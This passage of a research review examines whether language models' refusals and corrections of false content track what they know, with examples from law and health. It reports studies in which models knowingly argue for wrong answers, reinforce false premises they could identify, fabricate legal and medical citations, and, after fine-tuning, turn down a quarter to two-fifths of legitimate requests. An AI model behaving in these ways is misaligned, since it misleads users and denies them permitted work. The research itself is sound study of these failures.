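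Safety classifiers are also more likely to flag familiar harms. Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 6.1% of the English requests, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a new category for defamation. Llama Guard 3 still missed many claims that fitted none of its categories, such as a false account of falling full-time employment under President Biden.

The low refusal rates for Yu and colleagues' invented objects and the higher rates for *ADMIT*'s health claims also fit this explanation. But it is still an inference, because none of these studies examined how developers trained the models or compared versions of a model trained to refuse different things.

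Developers also have reasons not to make models refuse every falsehood. A novelist may need a news report about something that never happened, and a teacher may want an article with errors for students to find. Researchers need false passages to test RAG systems, and Peng and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both used language models to write theirs. It is unclear how much these uses influence developers' decisions, and none of the studies of refusal measured it.

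Khan and colleagues suggest a stricter policy for news articles, under which a model would write one only if it could verify the claims in reliable sources, with an exception for verified journalists. They tested the checking step by having Llama-3.3-70B search the web before writing, and it generated up to 53% less misinformation. But the system also blocked many true articles because it often failed to find confirmation. Without the search, the model had almost always written the true articles it was asked for.

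A web search can help establish whether a claim is true, but not why a user wants a passage that makes the claim. A false passage written for a classroom exercise may be identical to a poisoned passage. A model that refuses to write any false passage will also refuse teachers, while one that makes exceptions for legitimate purposes usually has to rely on the user's stated purpose.

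## Whether refusal follows what the model knows

A model that refuses to write a false passage may have recognised the falsehood, or it may only have reacted to the way the user asked. Comparing refusal rates on questions the model can and can't answer helps to distinguish these explanations. If refusal depends on knowledge, the model should refuse to write false passages more often when it knows the correct answer. Abstention, where the model declines to answer a question, should instead be more common when it doesn't know.

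Abstention should be more common where the model lacks the answer, so a question about who heads an obscure company should produce "I don't know" more often than one about who heads OpenAI. Refusals of false content can rise only where the model recognises that the content is false.

A study that counts both abstaining from a question and refusing to write a false passage as "refusal" can miss how each depends on what the model knows. Suppose the study asks a model a question about each of many facts and also requests a false passage about each. If the model is ideal, it answers the question and refuses the passage when it knows the fact. When it doesn't know the fact, it abstains from the question but writes the passage, because it can't spot the falsehood. It declines half the requests in both cases, so its refusals seem unrelated to its knowledge.

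### Two measures

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Refusal Index to measure how well a model's refusals match what it doesn't know. The index is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it would answer wrongly if it had to answer. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

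A single reply doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two rounds. In the first, the model may answer or abstain. In the second, it must answer the questions it declined. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model abstained and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers assume that a hidden tendency lies behind each of these yes-or-no outcomes and that the two tendencies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the four counts, and the index is

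(6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Refusal selectivity is simpler:

refusal rate on questions answered correctly − refusal rate on questions answered wrongly

Imagine that a model abstains on 50 questions out of 100 and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. The two measures depend on how many of its abstentions replaced wrong answers:

| Abstentions that replaced wrong answers | Refusal Index | Refusal selectivity |
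|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 points |
| 33 of 50 | 0.46 | −32 points |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | −60 points |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | −100 points |

Good abstention therefore makes selectivity strongly negative, while refusing falsehoods because they are false makes it positive. Selectivity also depends on how often a model refuses. If the model abstained on only ten questions, all of which it would have got wrong, the index would still be 1, but selectivity would be just −20 points. A selectivity near zero may therefore mean refusal has little to do with knowledge, or only that the model seldom refuses.

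### How well abstention follows ignorance

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from 2025. Prompts that urged caution made models abstain more but hardly changed the index. In five models given four prompts each, the standard deviation of the abstention rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. The more cautious prompts prevented more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

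More accurate models were not much better at choosing when to abstain. Accuracy explained less than a quarter of the variation in the index between models. A model's developer predicted its score better than its accuracy did. Claude models scored highest, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than expected from their accuracy. This suggests differences in training, though the study didn't examine how developers trained their models.

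Documents seem to weaken the link between refusal and what the model knows. In five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on Wikipedia questions without passages. It averaged 0.32 when the researchers mixed in an equal number of questions whose passages lacked the answer, and 0.24 when the added passages contradicted each other. The sets contained different questions, so the passages may not explain the whole drop. But irrelevant documents had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the selectivity of its abstentions was −1.5 points. After a failed search, when a RAG system most needs good abstention, its abstentions may be the least reliable sign of what the model knows.

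### Asking models to argue for wrong answers

*Who Flips?*, by Nikeghbal and colleagues, most directly tests whether content refusal follows knowledge. They took 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. They told seven models to argue for each of the three wrong options at four lengths, from one to ten sentences, for a total of 12 requests per question and 24,624 per model. The models were not allowed to hedge or hint that another option might be right.

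In a separate session, each model answered every question once, with no argument in view. A correct answer put the question in the "known" group. These are the shares of requests that the models refused:

| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.3% | 6.1% | +6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0% | 8.1% | +5.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 5.0% | 2.0% | +3.0 |
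| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.4% | 4.9% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.1% | 17.1% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5% | 43.3% | −2.9 |

Selectivity was positive in five of the seven models, but it averaged 1.8 points and never exceeded 6.2. Nikeghbal and colleagues conclude that refusal is only weakly related to baseline correctness. On questions it had answered correctly, even the most selective model wrote nearly 88% of the wrong arguments it was asked for.

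The effect of knowledge on refusal looks stronger as a ratio than as a difference. Qwen3.5-4B refused twice as often when it knew the answer than when it didn't, and Gemma-4-26B two and a half times as often. Knowledge may have had a real effect on these models, with the differences staying small because the models seldom refused overall. GPT-5.1 refused so rarely that its selectivity could hardly have differed from zero.

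Lucky guesses probably lowered the measured selectivity only slightly. The published rates imply that Qwen3.5-4B answered about 79% of the questions correctly. If it knew the answers to 72% and picked at random among four options for the rest, about 9% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Counting those questions as unknown would raise its selectivity from 6.2 to about 6.8 points.

The instructions are a more serious problem, because they let a model refuse only by replying with a fixed code meant for cases where it truly could not produce the argument. The code's wording also had the model call itself weak, which may have discouraged refusals. A model might be unable to argue for an option because it knows too much against it, or because it understands too little of the subject. Refusals of the second kind would be more common on questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and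 would offset some of the effect of the first kind. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B's selectivity is negative.

The task also gave models little reason to refuse. A bad argument about an exam question harms nobody, and students write such arguments as an exercise. Refusal may follow knowledge more closely when a false passage concerns a drug dose, because a model that recognises the error has a better reason to decline.

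*Who Flips?* covers law and health, but its results by subject are about persuasion, not refusal. When shown an argument for a wrong option, models gave up correct answers in an average of 74.7% of cases in professional law, 69.2% in virology and 63.3% in jurisprudence, compared with 20.9% in elementary mathematics. Models generally gave way most in the subjects where they most readily wrote arguments for wrong options. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a plausible case for a wrong answer in some subjects than in others.

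That pattern could affect the table above, which pools all 57 subjects. If models refuse more often in mathematics than in law, and also know more about mathematics, the pooled figures will show some positive selectivity even if knowledge doesn't affect refusal within either subject.

### Drug names that models knew

Another approach is to use only falsehoods that a model can surely recognise. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *When helpfulness backfires* with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol (acetaminophen). The team had earlier found that the five models in the study could match such names almost perfectly.

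For each of 50 drugs, the researchers asked each model for a persuasive letter saying that the drug under one name had new side effects and that people should take it under the other name instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote all 50 letters, and Llama3-8B wrote 47. Llama3-70B refused more often than the others, but only 21 times.

All these models are now old, and the study can't measure selectivity because it has no group of unknown drugs. It does show that knowledge alone was not enough to produce refusal, since the three OpenAI models knew nearly all the names and refused no requests.

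Small changes to the prompt led to many more refusals. When told that they could reject the request, GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 letters and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models changed little. When also reminded to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47, always with the correct explanation. With both hints, Llama3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31.

Permission to refuse gave the models no information about drugs, so they must have already had the relevant knowledge and not acted on it. The reminder is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as an instruction to recall the relationship between the two names, and in another as a statement that they meant the same drug, which would have supplied the missing fact.

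Given the two hints together, Llama3-8B began to refuse, but in 33 of 50 cases it did so without identifying the flaw, up from one case before. Counting only refusals would make this look like GPT-4's improvement, but there is much less sign that Llama3-8B was using what it knew.

The team then fine-tuned the two smallest models, which means training them further, on 300 examples. The examples paired the original requests with the refusals that larger models had given when they had both hints. The researchers tested the result on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples:

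| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused with the correct reason, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The change carried over to other pairs of equivalent names, such as writers and their pseudonyms. The models' scores on general tests barely fell. Chen, Gao and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned models 20 reasonable requests, including some for letters about real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12.

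The researchers see this as a good balance because the models explained each refusal, but one model turned down a quarter of the legitimate requests and the other two-fifths. Twenty cases are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that the models learned to distrust this sort of letter in general, as well as to check whether two names mean the same thing. Only the refusals based on that check follow what the models know.

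### False assumptions inside questions

Users often ask questions that take something false for granted, rather than stating a claim for checking or asking for a false text. The best response is to correct the false assumption. Two studies tested whether models do this when they know the truth.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested models on the positions of four German parties on up to 38 policies. To find out what a model knew, they asked it three times whether a party held a position and three times whether it did not. They counted all six answers correct as a strong correct belief, and none or one correct as a false belief. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, which the party does not want. People read each reply and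 judged whether it rejected the false assumption, accepted it or did neither clearly.

GPT-4o rejected 38% of the false assumptions, Llama-3-8B 21% and Mistral-7B 10%. GPT-4o's knowledge made a clear difference. When it had a strong correct belief, it rejected the assumption in all three replies for 53% of the questions. When it had a false belief, it accepted the assumption in all three replies for 85%. The pattern was less clear for Llama-3-8B, but it also rejected more assumptions as its knowledge improved. Mistral-7B mostly accepted the assumption even when it had the correct knowledge.

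This link is stronger than the one in *Who Flips?*, but part of it may come from the knowledge test. GPT-4o answered 90% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 64% when it was no. A model had to answer no three times to show a strong correct belief. The top group may contain the subjects on which GPT-4o tended most to disagree, as well as those it knew best. That tendency would also help it reject false assumptions.

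GPT-4o was also unusually likely to reject false assumptions about the far-right AfD, even on questions where its knowledge was weak. It rejected the assumption in all three replies to 25% of those questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues describe this as a general effect that does not depend on knowledge. They also counted it as a rejection when the model replied that it lacked the knowledge to answer, so some of the rejections may have been abstentions.

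In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) tested 15 language models on questions that assume false rumours circulating online are true. One question is how far from a 5G tower a person should live to avoid radiation, which assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. The researchers collected questions from chatbot conversations and social media, and had GPT-4 write more. A language model scored the replies from 1, for reinforcing the falsehood, to 5, for fully correcting it.

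Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the falsehood in 57% of its replies, GPT-4 in 37% and o1, the best model, in 26%. All the models did much better when a user asked directly whether a claim was true. In a separate multiple-choice test of the underlying claims, Llama-3.1-70B was right 81.8% of the time. Even if it had reinforced every claim it misjudged, that would explain only about 18 of the 57 percentage points. It therefore reinforced something it could identify as false in about two-fifths of its replies, though this estimate is very rough because the multiple-choice test also included true claims.

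Knowledge still helped. In three open models, replies tended to be worse when the model was more uncertain about the claim, with correlations of about −0.5. On rumours from 2025, which most of the models could not have seen in training, most models reinforced the falsehood over 70% of the time. Few replies suggested checking the rumour, which a model could have done without having seen it before.

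Guo and colleagues also had each model first judge whether a question contained misinformation, then warned it if the answer was yes. This raised the share of replies that identified and corrected the falsehood, as did giving the model search results. But more than half of the replies were still inadequate.

### The same falsehood with and without a task

A question about 5G towers and a request to verify a claim about them differ in several ways. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, made a closer comparison with 300 false premises in 21 domains. They gave each premise to eight models by itself and then inside an ordinary work task, with some background and a description of the output required. The second column of the table covers only premises that the model had corrected when it saw them alone:

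| Model | Corrected alone | Of those, left uncorrected in a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

Since the premise and the model were the same in both conditions, a lack of knowledge can't explain the change. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-Plus both corrected nearly all the premises when they were presented alone, but inside a task GPT-5.1 failed to correct more than four times as many as Qwen3.5-Plus.

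The second column probably overstates how often a single request would go uncorrected. Each premise had up to ten task versions, and the median number of tries needed to make a model comply was between one and four, so one success in several tries seems to have been enough to count. The tasks also discouraged unsolicited comments, and a model that followed that instruction would stay silent about an error. The result therefore partly reflects a conflict between following users' instructions and correcting their errors, and it doesn't show that models ignore falsehoods whenever they are given a task.

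Chen, Lin and colleagues compared 134 pairs of replies from Qwen3.5-9B to find out what happened inside the model. The model gave the false words about the same probability with and without the task, with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers take this as evidence that the model still registered the error. That goes too far, because the words would probably be about equally likely in both cases whether they were true or false.

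They got better evidence by changing the model's internal activity. They computed the average difference between its activity when it corrected a premise and when it complied, then added this difference to its activity as it replied. With this addition, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 58.2% of the cases where it had previously corrected none. The addition contained no facts about any particular premise, so the model must have had much of the necessary knowledge available.

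### Recalling an answer and recognising a falsehood

All these studies need a test of what the model knows, but the usual test may not match the task. The usual test is a question such as "Who runs OpenAI?", which requires the model to produce a name, whereas to refuse to answer from a passage about Tim Cook, it only has to recognise that his name is wrong.

A model can judge whether an answer is correct without being able to produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce them. When further training on other subjects made them forget, they lost the ability to produce answers before the ability to judge them. A model that can only judge answers would fail an open question and so count as not knowing the fact,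 although it might well recognise a false claim about it. Its refusals would then count as refusals on unknown facts, which would lower selectivity.

The opposite error can occur when a fact changes. Davidson and colleagues trained the models on one answer and later on a replacement. The models then gave the new answer to open questions but often still accepted the old one when asked to judge it. If a company changed its chief executive and a model learned both names this way, the model could name the current chief executive correctly and still accept a passage that names the previous one.

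A test of content refusal should therefore include a question about the particular falsehood as well as the open question. The multiple-choice questions in *Who Flips?* nearly do this, since they include the wrong options, but choosing the best of four answers is easier than judging one claim alone.

### Why law and health can't simply be pooled

No published study appears to have compared refusal rates for known and unknown questions within law or within health. Chen, Gao and colleagues tested only drug names that the models knew. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) measures whether models correct false premises in health, finance and law, but it sorts questions into basic and advanced, which is at best a rough guide to what a given model knows. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and used a language model to check 1,600 replies. The check found no refusals, so the results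 cannot show whether refusal depends on what the models know.

It would be tempting to fill the gap by combining data from the two fields. A hypothetical example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each field, and someone asks it to write one false passage about each. In law, the model knows 40 of the answers and refuses 10% of the requests. In health, it knows 80 of the answers and refuses 50%, perhaps because its developer trained it to be careful about medicine. Within each field, it refuses at the same rate whether or not it knows the answer:

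| | Known: refused | Unknown: refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 0 points |
| Health | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 44 of 120 (36.7%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | +16.7 points |

The pooled selectivity of about 17 points is nearly three times the highest figure in *Who Flips?*, even though knowledge has no effect on refusal. The gap arises because two-thirds of the known questions are about health, where the model refuses often, while three-quarters of the unknown ones are about law, where it rarely refuses. The field is a confounder because it affects both what the model knows and how often it refuses.

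Confounding can also hide a real effect or reverse it. If the model knew 80 of the answers in law and 40 in health, with the same refusal rates, pooled selectivity would be about −17 points, and the model would seem to refuse mainly when it didn't know the answer.

Calculating selectivity within each field and then averaging removes this problem, but others remain within a field. False claims about vaccines are widely debunked and regarded as harmful, so a model has probably both learned the truth about them and been trained to refuse them. A false claim about the dose of a rare drug may be just as dangerous but much less familiar. Khan and colleagues' comparison of false claims about the United States and Eswatini has the same problem.

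### How to isolate the effect of knowledge

Sorting questions by what a model already knows will always leave doubts of this kind. A better experiment would change what the model knows and keep everything else the same.

Invented facts like those of Davidson and colleagues could be used to test whether a model's knowledge affects its refusals. A researcher could write several hundred facts about fictitious drugs and statutes, train a model on only a random half of them, and then ask for a false passage about every fact, using the same wording each time. Because the split is random, the falsehoods in the two halves should be equally serious and plausible. A higher refusal rate on the learned half would then be an effect of knowledge. Analyzing the drugs and statutes separately would show whether the effect differs between health and law.

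The experiment would also need requests for true passages about the same facts. If training on a drug made the model refuse true and false passages about it equally often, the model would have learned caution about that drug. The scoring should count abstention, content refusal and correction separately, because abstention should become less common as the model learns more, while content refusal and correction should become more common.

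Such a test needs roughly 430 facts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 5%. *Who Flips?* averaged only 36 questions per subject, too few to detect a difference of that size within law or virology alone.

A model may learn a fact less firmly from ten sentences about an invented drug than from thousands of mentions of a real one, and its training text contains no warnings that lies about the invented drug can kill. So if the experiment found no effect, knowledge might still affect refusals about real medicines. A second version could use real facts that a model gets wrong, train it on the correct answers to a random half, and compare refusals on the two halves. Most of these drugs and laws would be obscure, since those are the ones a current model is likely to get wrong.

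## What the evidence shows in law and in health

Without such an experiment, the evidence on law and health comes from studies designed for other purposes. Most measure whether models correct or repeat a falsehood, and few check what each model knew beforehand.

The two fields differ in what a model is likely to have learned. Legal rules vary by place and change over time. In England and the United States, a contract generally needs "consideration", meaning that each side gives something in return, but in France and Germany it doesn't. A model may have learned both rules and still have to work out which one the user needs. Most medical facts hold everywhere, and doctors and fact-checkers have often debunked the popular myths, but models have probably read far less about niche remedies and rare diseases.

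Researchers also have different ways to check answers in the two fields. They can often compare a medical answer with a systematic review, which combines the results of many trials. They can look up a legal citation in a database of court decisions, but these databases have gaps, and a real case may not support the point it is cited for.

A study that tested models in the same way on false health and legal claims found little overall difference in how reliably they corrected them, although the evidence above might suggest that they would do better on health.

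### The same test in both fields

*AdversaRiskQA* contains 400 prompts, 200 about health and 100 each about finance and law. Each one opens with "As we know", followed by a false statement and then a question. In one prompt, the false statement is that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer, and the question is how diet is related to the risk of the disease.

The researchers began with true statements and used GPT-5 to help turn them into false premises. The health statements came from a collection of claims supported by good medical evidence, and the legal ones from expert answers on the website Law Stack Exchange. In each field, half the questions are "basic", about widely available facts that were probably in models' training data, and half are "advanced", requiring specialised knowledge.

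Six models answered the questions: GPT-5, two open models from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family. GPT-5-mini then judged whether someone reading each reply would realise that the premise was false, and its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 90–95% of a sample. These are the shares of false premises that the models corrected:

| Field and level | Average of six models | GPT-5 | Average after exclusions |
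|---|---|---|---|
| Health, basic | 79.5% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Health, advanced | 64.7% | 87% | 78.5% |
| Finance, basic | 91.7% | 96% | 98.2% |
| Finance, advanced | 71.7% | 82% | 78.3% |
| Law, basic | 70.0% | 94% | 77.6% |
| Law, advanced | 76.0% | 92% | 88.1% |

The models corrected 72% of the false premises in health and 73% in law, averaged over basic and advanced questions. They did better in health on the basic questions, as one would expect if health myths are more widely debunked, but better in law on the advanced ones.

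Four of the six models corrected advanced legal premises more often than basic ones. The researchers suggest that detailed questions give a model more context, or that its training text contains many popular myths about the law. With only 50 legal questions at each level, the six-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

Some replies were empty, repeated the prompt or contained stray formatting. The first two columns count these as failures to correct. The last column excludes every question on which any model gave such a reply. The published percentages imply that this removed 105 of the 200 health questions and 40 of the 100 legal ones.

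The dropped questions were not a random sample. In law, many concerned police powers, criminal liability and rights during detention, and in health, they often concerned pregnancy, mental health or treatment. The researchers suspect that safety mechanisms stopped some of the replies. If so, some of the "failures" were a kind of content refusal, and neither way of counting would count them as refusals.

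The false premises did not clearly make the rest of an answer less accurate. The researchers had Qwen3-30B answer the questions with and without the false premise, and checked each factual statement in its replies by web search. With the premise, its replies contained on average 0.8 fewer correct facts in health and about one more in law, where they were also longer.

### Whether difficulty can stand in for missing knowledge

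*AdversaRiskQA* assumes that models know the basic facts better than the advanced ones, but it doesn't test whether each model knew each fact. The 15-point drop from basic to advanced questions in health therefore doesn't show that knowledge helps models correct false premises.

People often get some basic facts wrong. Five of the six models accepted the false premise that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, when it was a kidney. Five also accepted the false premise that police may demand identification from anyone at any time without a reason. Models may have read these myths nearly as often as the truth, so a model can be familiar with a subject and still not know the right answer.

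The follow-up question also affects whether a model corrects the false claim. After the false claim about identification, the question is who authorises a search warrant, and a model can correctly answer that a judge does without mentioning identification. The question about diet and prostate cancer is hard to answer without addressing the claim about milk, and all six models corrected it. The follow-up question can't explain every case, though. All six also corrected the premise that people have no right to remain silent, even though the question was about how long a traffic stop can last.

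The basic and advanced levels don't mean the same thing in law as in health. People sorted the health statements into levels, while GPT-5 picked out the legal ones, with general principles for the basic level and more complex, specialised points for the advanced level. An advanced legal question may therefore state clearly which country's law applies, and that would make it easier to check against what the model knows.

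For these reasons, difficulty is a poor substitute for asking each model about the fact directly. The drop on health questions is still some evidence that knowledge matters, since models probably know obscure medical facts less well. GPT-5's score fell by only three points, which could mean that it knew most of the advanced facts or that it is good at detecting doubtful premises.

### Legal tools that search before answering

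Researchers identified false legal premises as a problem before these models existed. *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, found that language models often failed to correct users' mistaken assumptions about the law, as Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) recount in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

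Legal research companies have since added document searches to their products. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the tools' hallucination rate as 17–33%. The team first released its results in May 2024, so the results describe early versions of these products. Access to a legal database did not prevent fabrication, but the results don't show whether the underlying models knew the right answers.

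Das and colleagues tested eight newer RAG systems, each combining one of two retrievers with GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of two open models. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares vectors. The systems answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if any claim was unsupported or contradicted. The best overall system, BM25 with GPT-5, hallucinated in 20% of its answers about the GDPR and 8% of those about the civil code.

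Only 13 of the 317 questions had a false premise. One asks how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the law contains no such requirement. A legal expert outside the team also wrote 142 new questions, many of them with false premises. The published percentages imply these numbers of hallucinated answers to false-premise questions:

| System | Original set (13 questions) | Expert's set (57 questions) |
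|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 0 | 18 (32%) |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 2 (15%) | 18 (32%) |
| BM25 with GPT-4 | 4 (31%) | 9 (16%) |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 3 (23%) | 5 (9%) |
| BM25 with Llama-3.1-8B | 5 (38%) | 27 (47%) |
| E5 with Llama-3.1-8B | 8 (62%) | 25 (44%) |

BM25 with GPT-5 had a perfect score on the original set, but the set's 13 questions are too few to rely on. A system that hallucinates in 20% of its answers would still answer 13 questions without hallucinating about 5% of the time. On the expert's larger set, which may also have been harder, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in nearly a third of its answers.

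GPT-4 appears to beat GPT-5 on the larger set, but the scoring makes this uncertain. An answer that correctly rejects the premise still counts as hallucinated if it adds one unsupported claim, and GPT-5's answers generally contained more claims. The main measure also seems to miss some errors. Across all the expert's questions on the GDPR, E5 with GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 4.2% but a "strict" rate of 18.3%. The paper defines the strict rate as counting only contradicted claims. The main rate should include those claims too, so the strict rate should never be higher. The researchers may have compared the claims with different texts for each measure. On the strict measure, GPT-5 did as well as GPT-4 or better.

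On the expert's set, the six systems in the table hallucinated more often, on average, when a question contained a false premise. For the GDPR, they hallucinated in an average of 29% of their answers to false-premise questions, compared with 22% for all questions. For the civil code, the figures were 31% and 25%. Das and colleagues report no test of the models without documents, so the extra errors could come from missing legal knowledge, unhelpful passages or a tendency to accept what the user assumes.

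### Citations that are hard to check

A lawyer who cites an invented case can mislead a court. Naboulsi compared how often models fabricate citations in US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Twelve versions of open models, at different stages of training, answered 900 questions without retrieval. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for sources that don't exist.

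A program first looked up each citation in online databases. If it couldn't find an academic or medical work, it could label the citation "fabricated". If it couldn't find a legal case, it labelled the citation "unverifiable", because even its best database of court decisions is incomplete. This rule prevents real cases that are missing from the database from being labelled fabricated, but cases the model invented will usually be labelled unverifiable too.

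The choice of how to treat unverifiable citations has a very large effect. Across all three fields, the program labelled 8,860 citations real, 17,504 fabricated and 14,476 unverifiable. Those numbers give three quite different fabrication rates:

| Treatment of unverifiable citations | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as not fabricated | 42.9% |
| Leave them out | 66.4% |
| Count them as fabricated | 78.3% |

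None of these is a good estimate of the true rate, because the program's labels matched a person's on only 46% of an earlier sample. But a study that used the first method would report a lower rate in a field just because that field's citations were harder to check.

Naboulsi therefore had a language model search the web for the citations the program had not confirmed, which resolved most of them. In an earlier pilot without this step, 64–91% of the legal replies that cited anything were unusable because all their citations were unverifiable. In the main study, the figure was about 4%, still far above the 0.1% in medicine.

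The web search probably introduced a different error. The model could not search the database of court decisions, and it spent less effort on legal citations than on the others. It judged 57% of the legal citations it examined to be real, compared with 34% of the academic and 27% of the medical ones. It judged nearly half the legal citations after one search and called 90% of those real. A single search may confirm that a case exists without confirming the cited volume and page number. Naboulsi's rules count a real case name with the wrong reference as a fabrication, so the study may have missed many such fabrications.

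Among fully trained models answering questions about well-known sources, Naboulsi's regression estimates imply that the odds of a reply containing a fabricated citation were about 40% lower in law than in academic literature. This difference is hard to interpret, because models may know famous court cases better or the checks may have missed more of the legal fabrications.

Comparing obscure sources with well-known ones gives a rough test of whether missing knowledge leads to fabrication. The same estimates imply that the odds of fabrication were about 2.7 times as high for obscure sources in medicine, but only 1.2 times as high in law. The medical figure fits the idea that models fabricate more where they know less. The legal figure is harder to trust, because an undercount of legal fabrications could hide much of the difference.

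The prompt, as well as the models' knowledge, affected how often they fabricated citations. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of replies with a fabricated one from 34% to 74% in models that had gone through later training. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning citations, raised it only to 45%. The request for citations increased fabrication in both law and medicine, though it can't have changed what the models knew. The request resembles the required form fields that led GPT-5.5 to invent public reactions. Part of the increase occurred because a reply with more citations has more chances to include a false one.

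### COVID-19 and other health claims

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models resist false documents on two kinds of medical question. The questions, 22 about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, come from the 2020 and 2021 rounds of TREC, a series of evaluations for search technology. Each is about whether a treatment works, such as whether a pneumonia vaccine can prevent COVID-19 or whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web documents about each treatment as helpful or harmful, depending largely on whether the documents agreed with the medical evidence.

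Six models answered each question without documents and then with one document at a time. A separate model judged whether each answer took the correct side. The table shows the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions:

| Model | COVID-19: no document | COVID-19: harmful document | Other health: no document | Other health: harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 70.3% | 88.9% | 37.7% |
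| GPT-5 | 86.3% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.3% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 86.3% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 33.7% |
| Phi-4 | 95.3% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 57.9% | 81.6% | 38.3% |

Every model resisted harmful documents better on COVID-19 than on other health topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The training data may have contained a lot of pandemic misinformation, which made the models better at resisting it, and developers may have paid special attention to COVID-19 in later safety training. The study measured neither exposure to misinformation nor safety training.

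The models' answers without documents help test whether they had simply learned more about COVID-19 than about other topics. This could explain the whole difference for Phi-4, which scored 29 points higher on COVID-19 both without documents and with a harmful one. It can't explain the results for GPT-4.1, which scored slightly lower on COVID-19 without documents. With harmful documents, its score fell by only 16 points on COVID-19, compared with 51 on other topics. GPT-5 shows a similar pattern. For both GPT models, the correct answers about COVID-19 seem to have been harder to overturn, or the harmful documents less persuasive.

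The COVID-19 documents may have been less convincing than the others. They came from news articles published early in the pandemic, while the others came from a broad collection of web pages. A news report may state a false claim more cautiously than a page promoting a home remedy, and a model may also recognise an article from early 2020 as out of date.

As a partial check on this, the study also used false documents that a language model had written from scratch, with the same method for both sets of questions. These reduced accuracy much more, but the difference between the topics remained. GPT-5 answered correctly 31.1% of the time on COVID-19 and 2.6% on other topics, and GPT-4.1 did so 19.2% and 4.4% of the time. The source of the documents therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the model that wrote the false documents may have been more cautious about COVID-19,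 which would have made those texts weaker too.

Another comparison used no documents, so differences between documents can't explain its results. The researchers reworded each question so that the user seemed to believe the wrong answer. For a treatment that doesn't work, the user says that a doctor recommended it and asks how it works. For a treatment that works, the user expresses disbelief and asks the model to agree. Compared with the neutral wording, this lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 15 points on general health questions but by less than two points on COVID-19.

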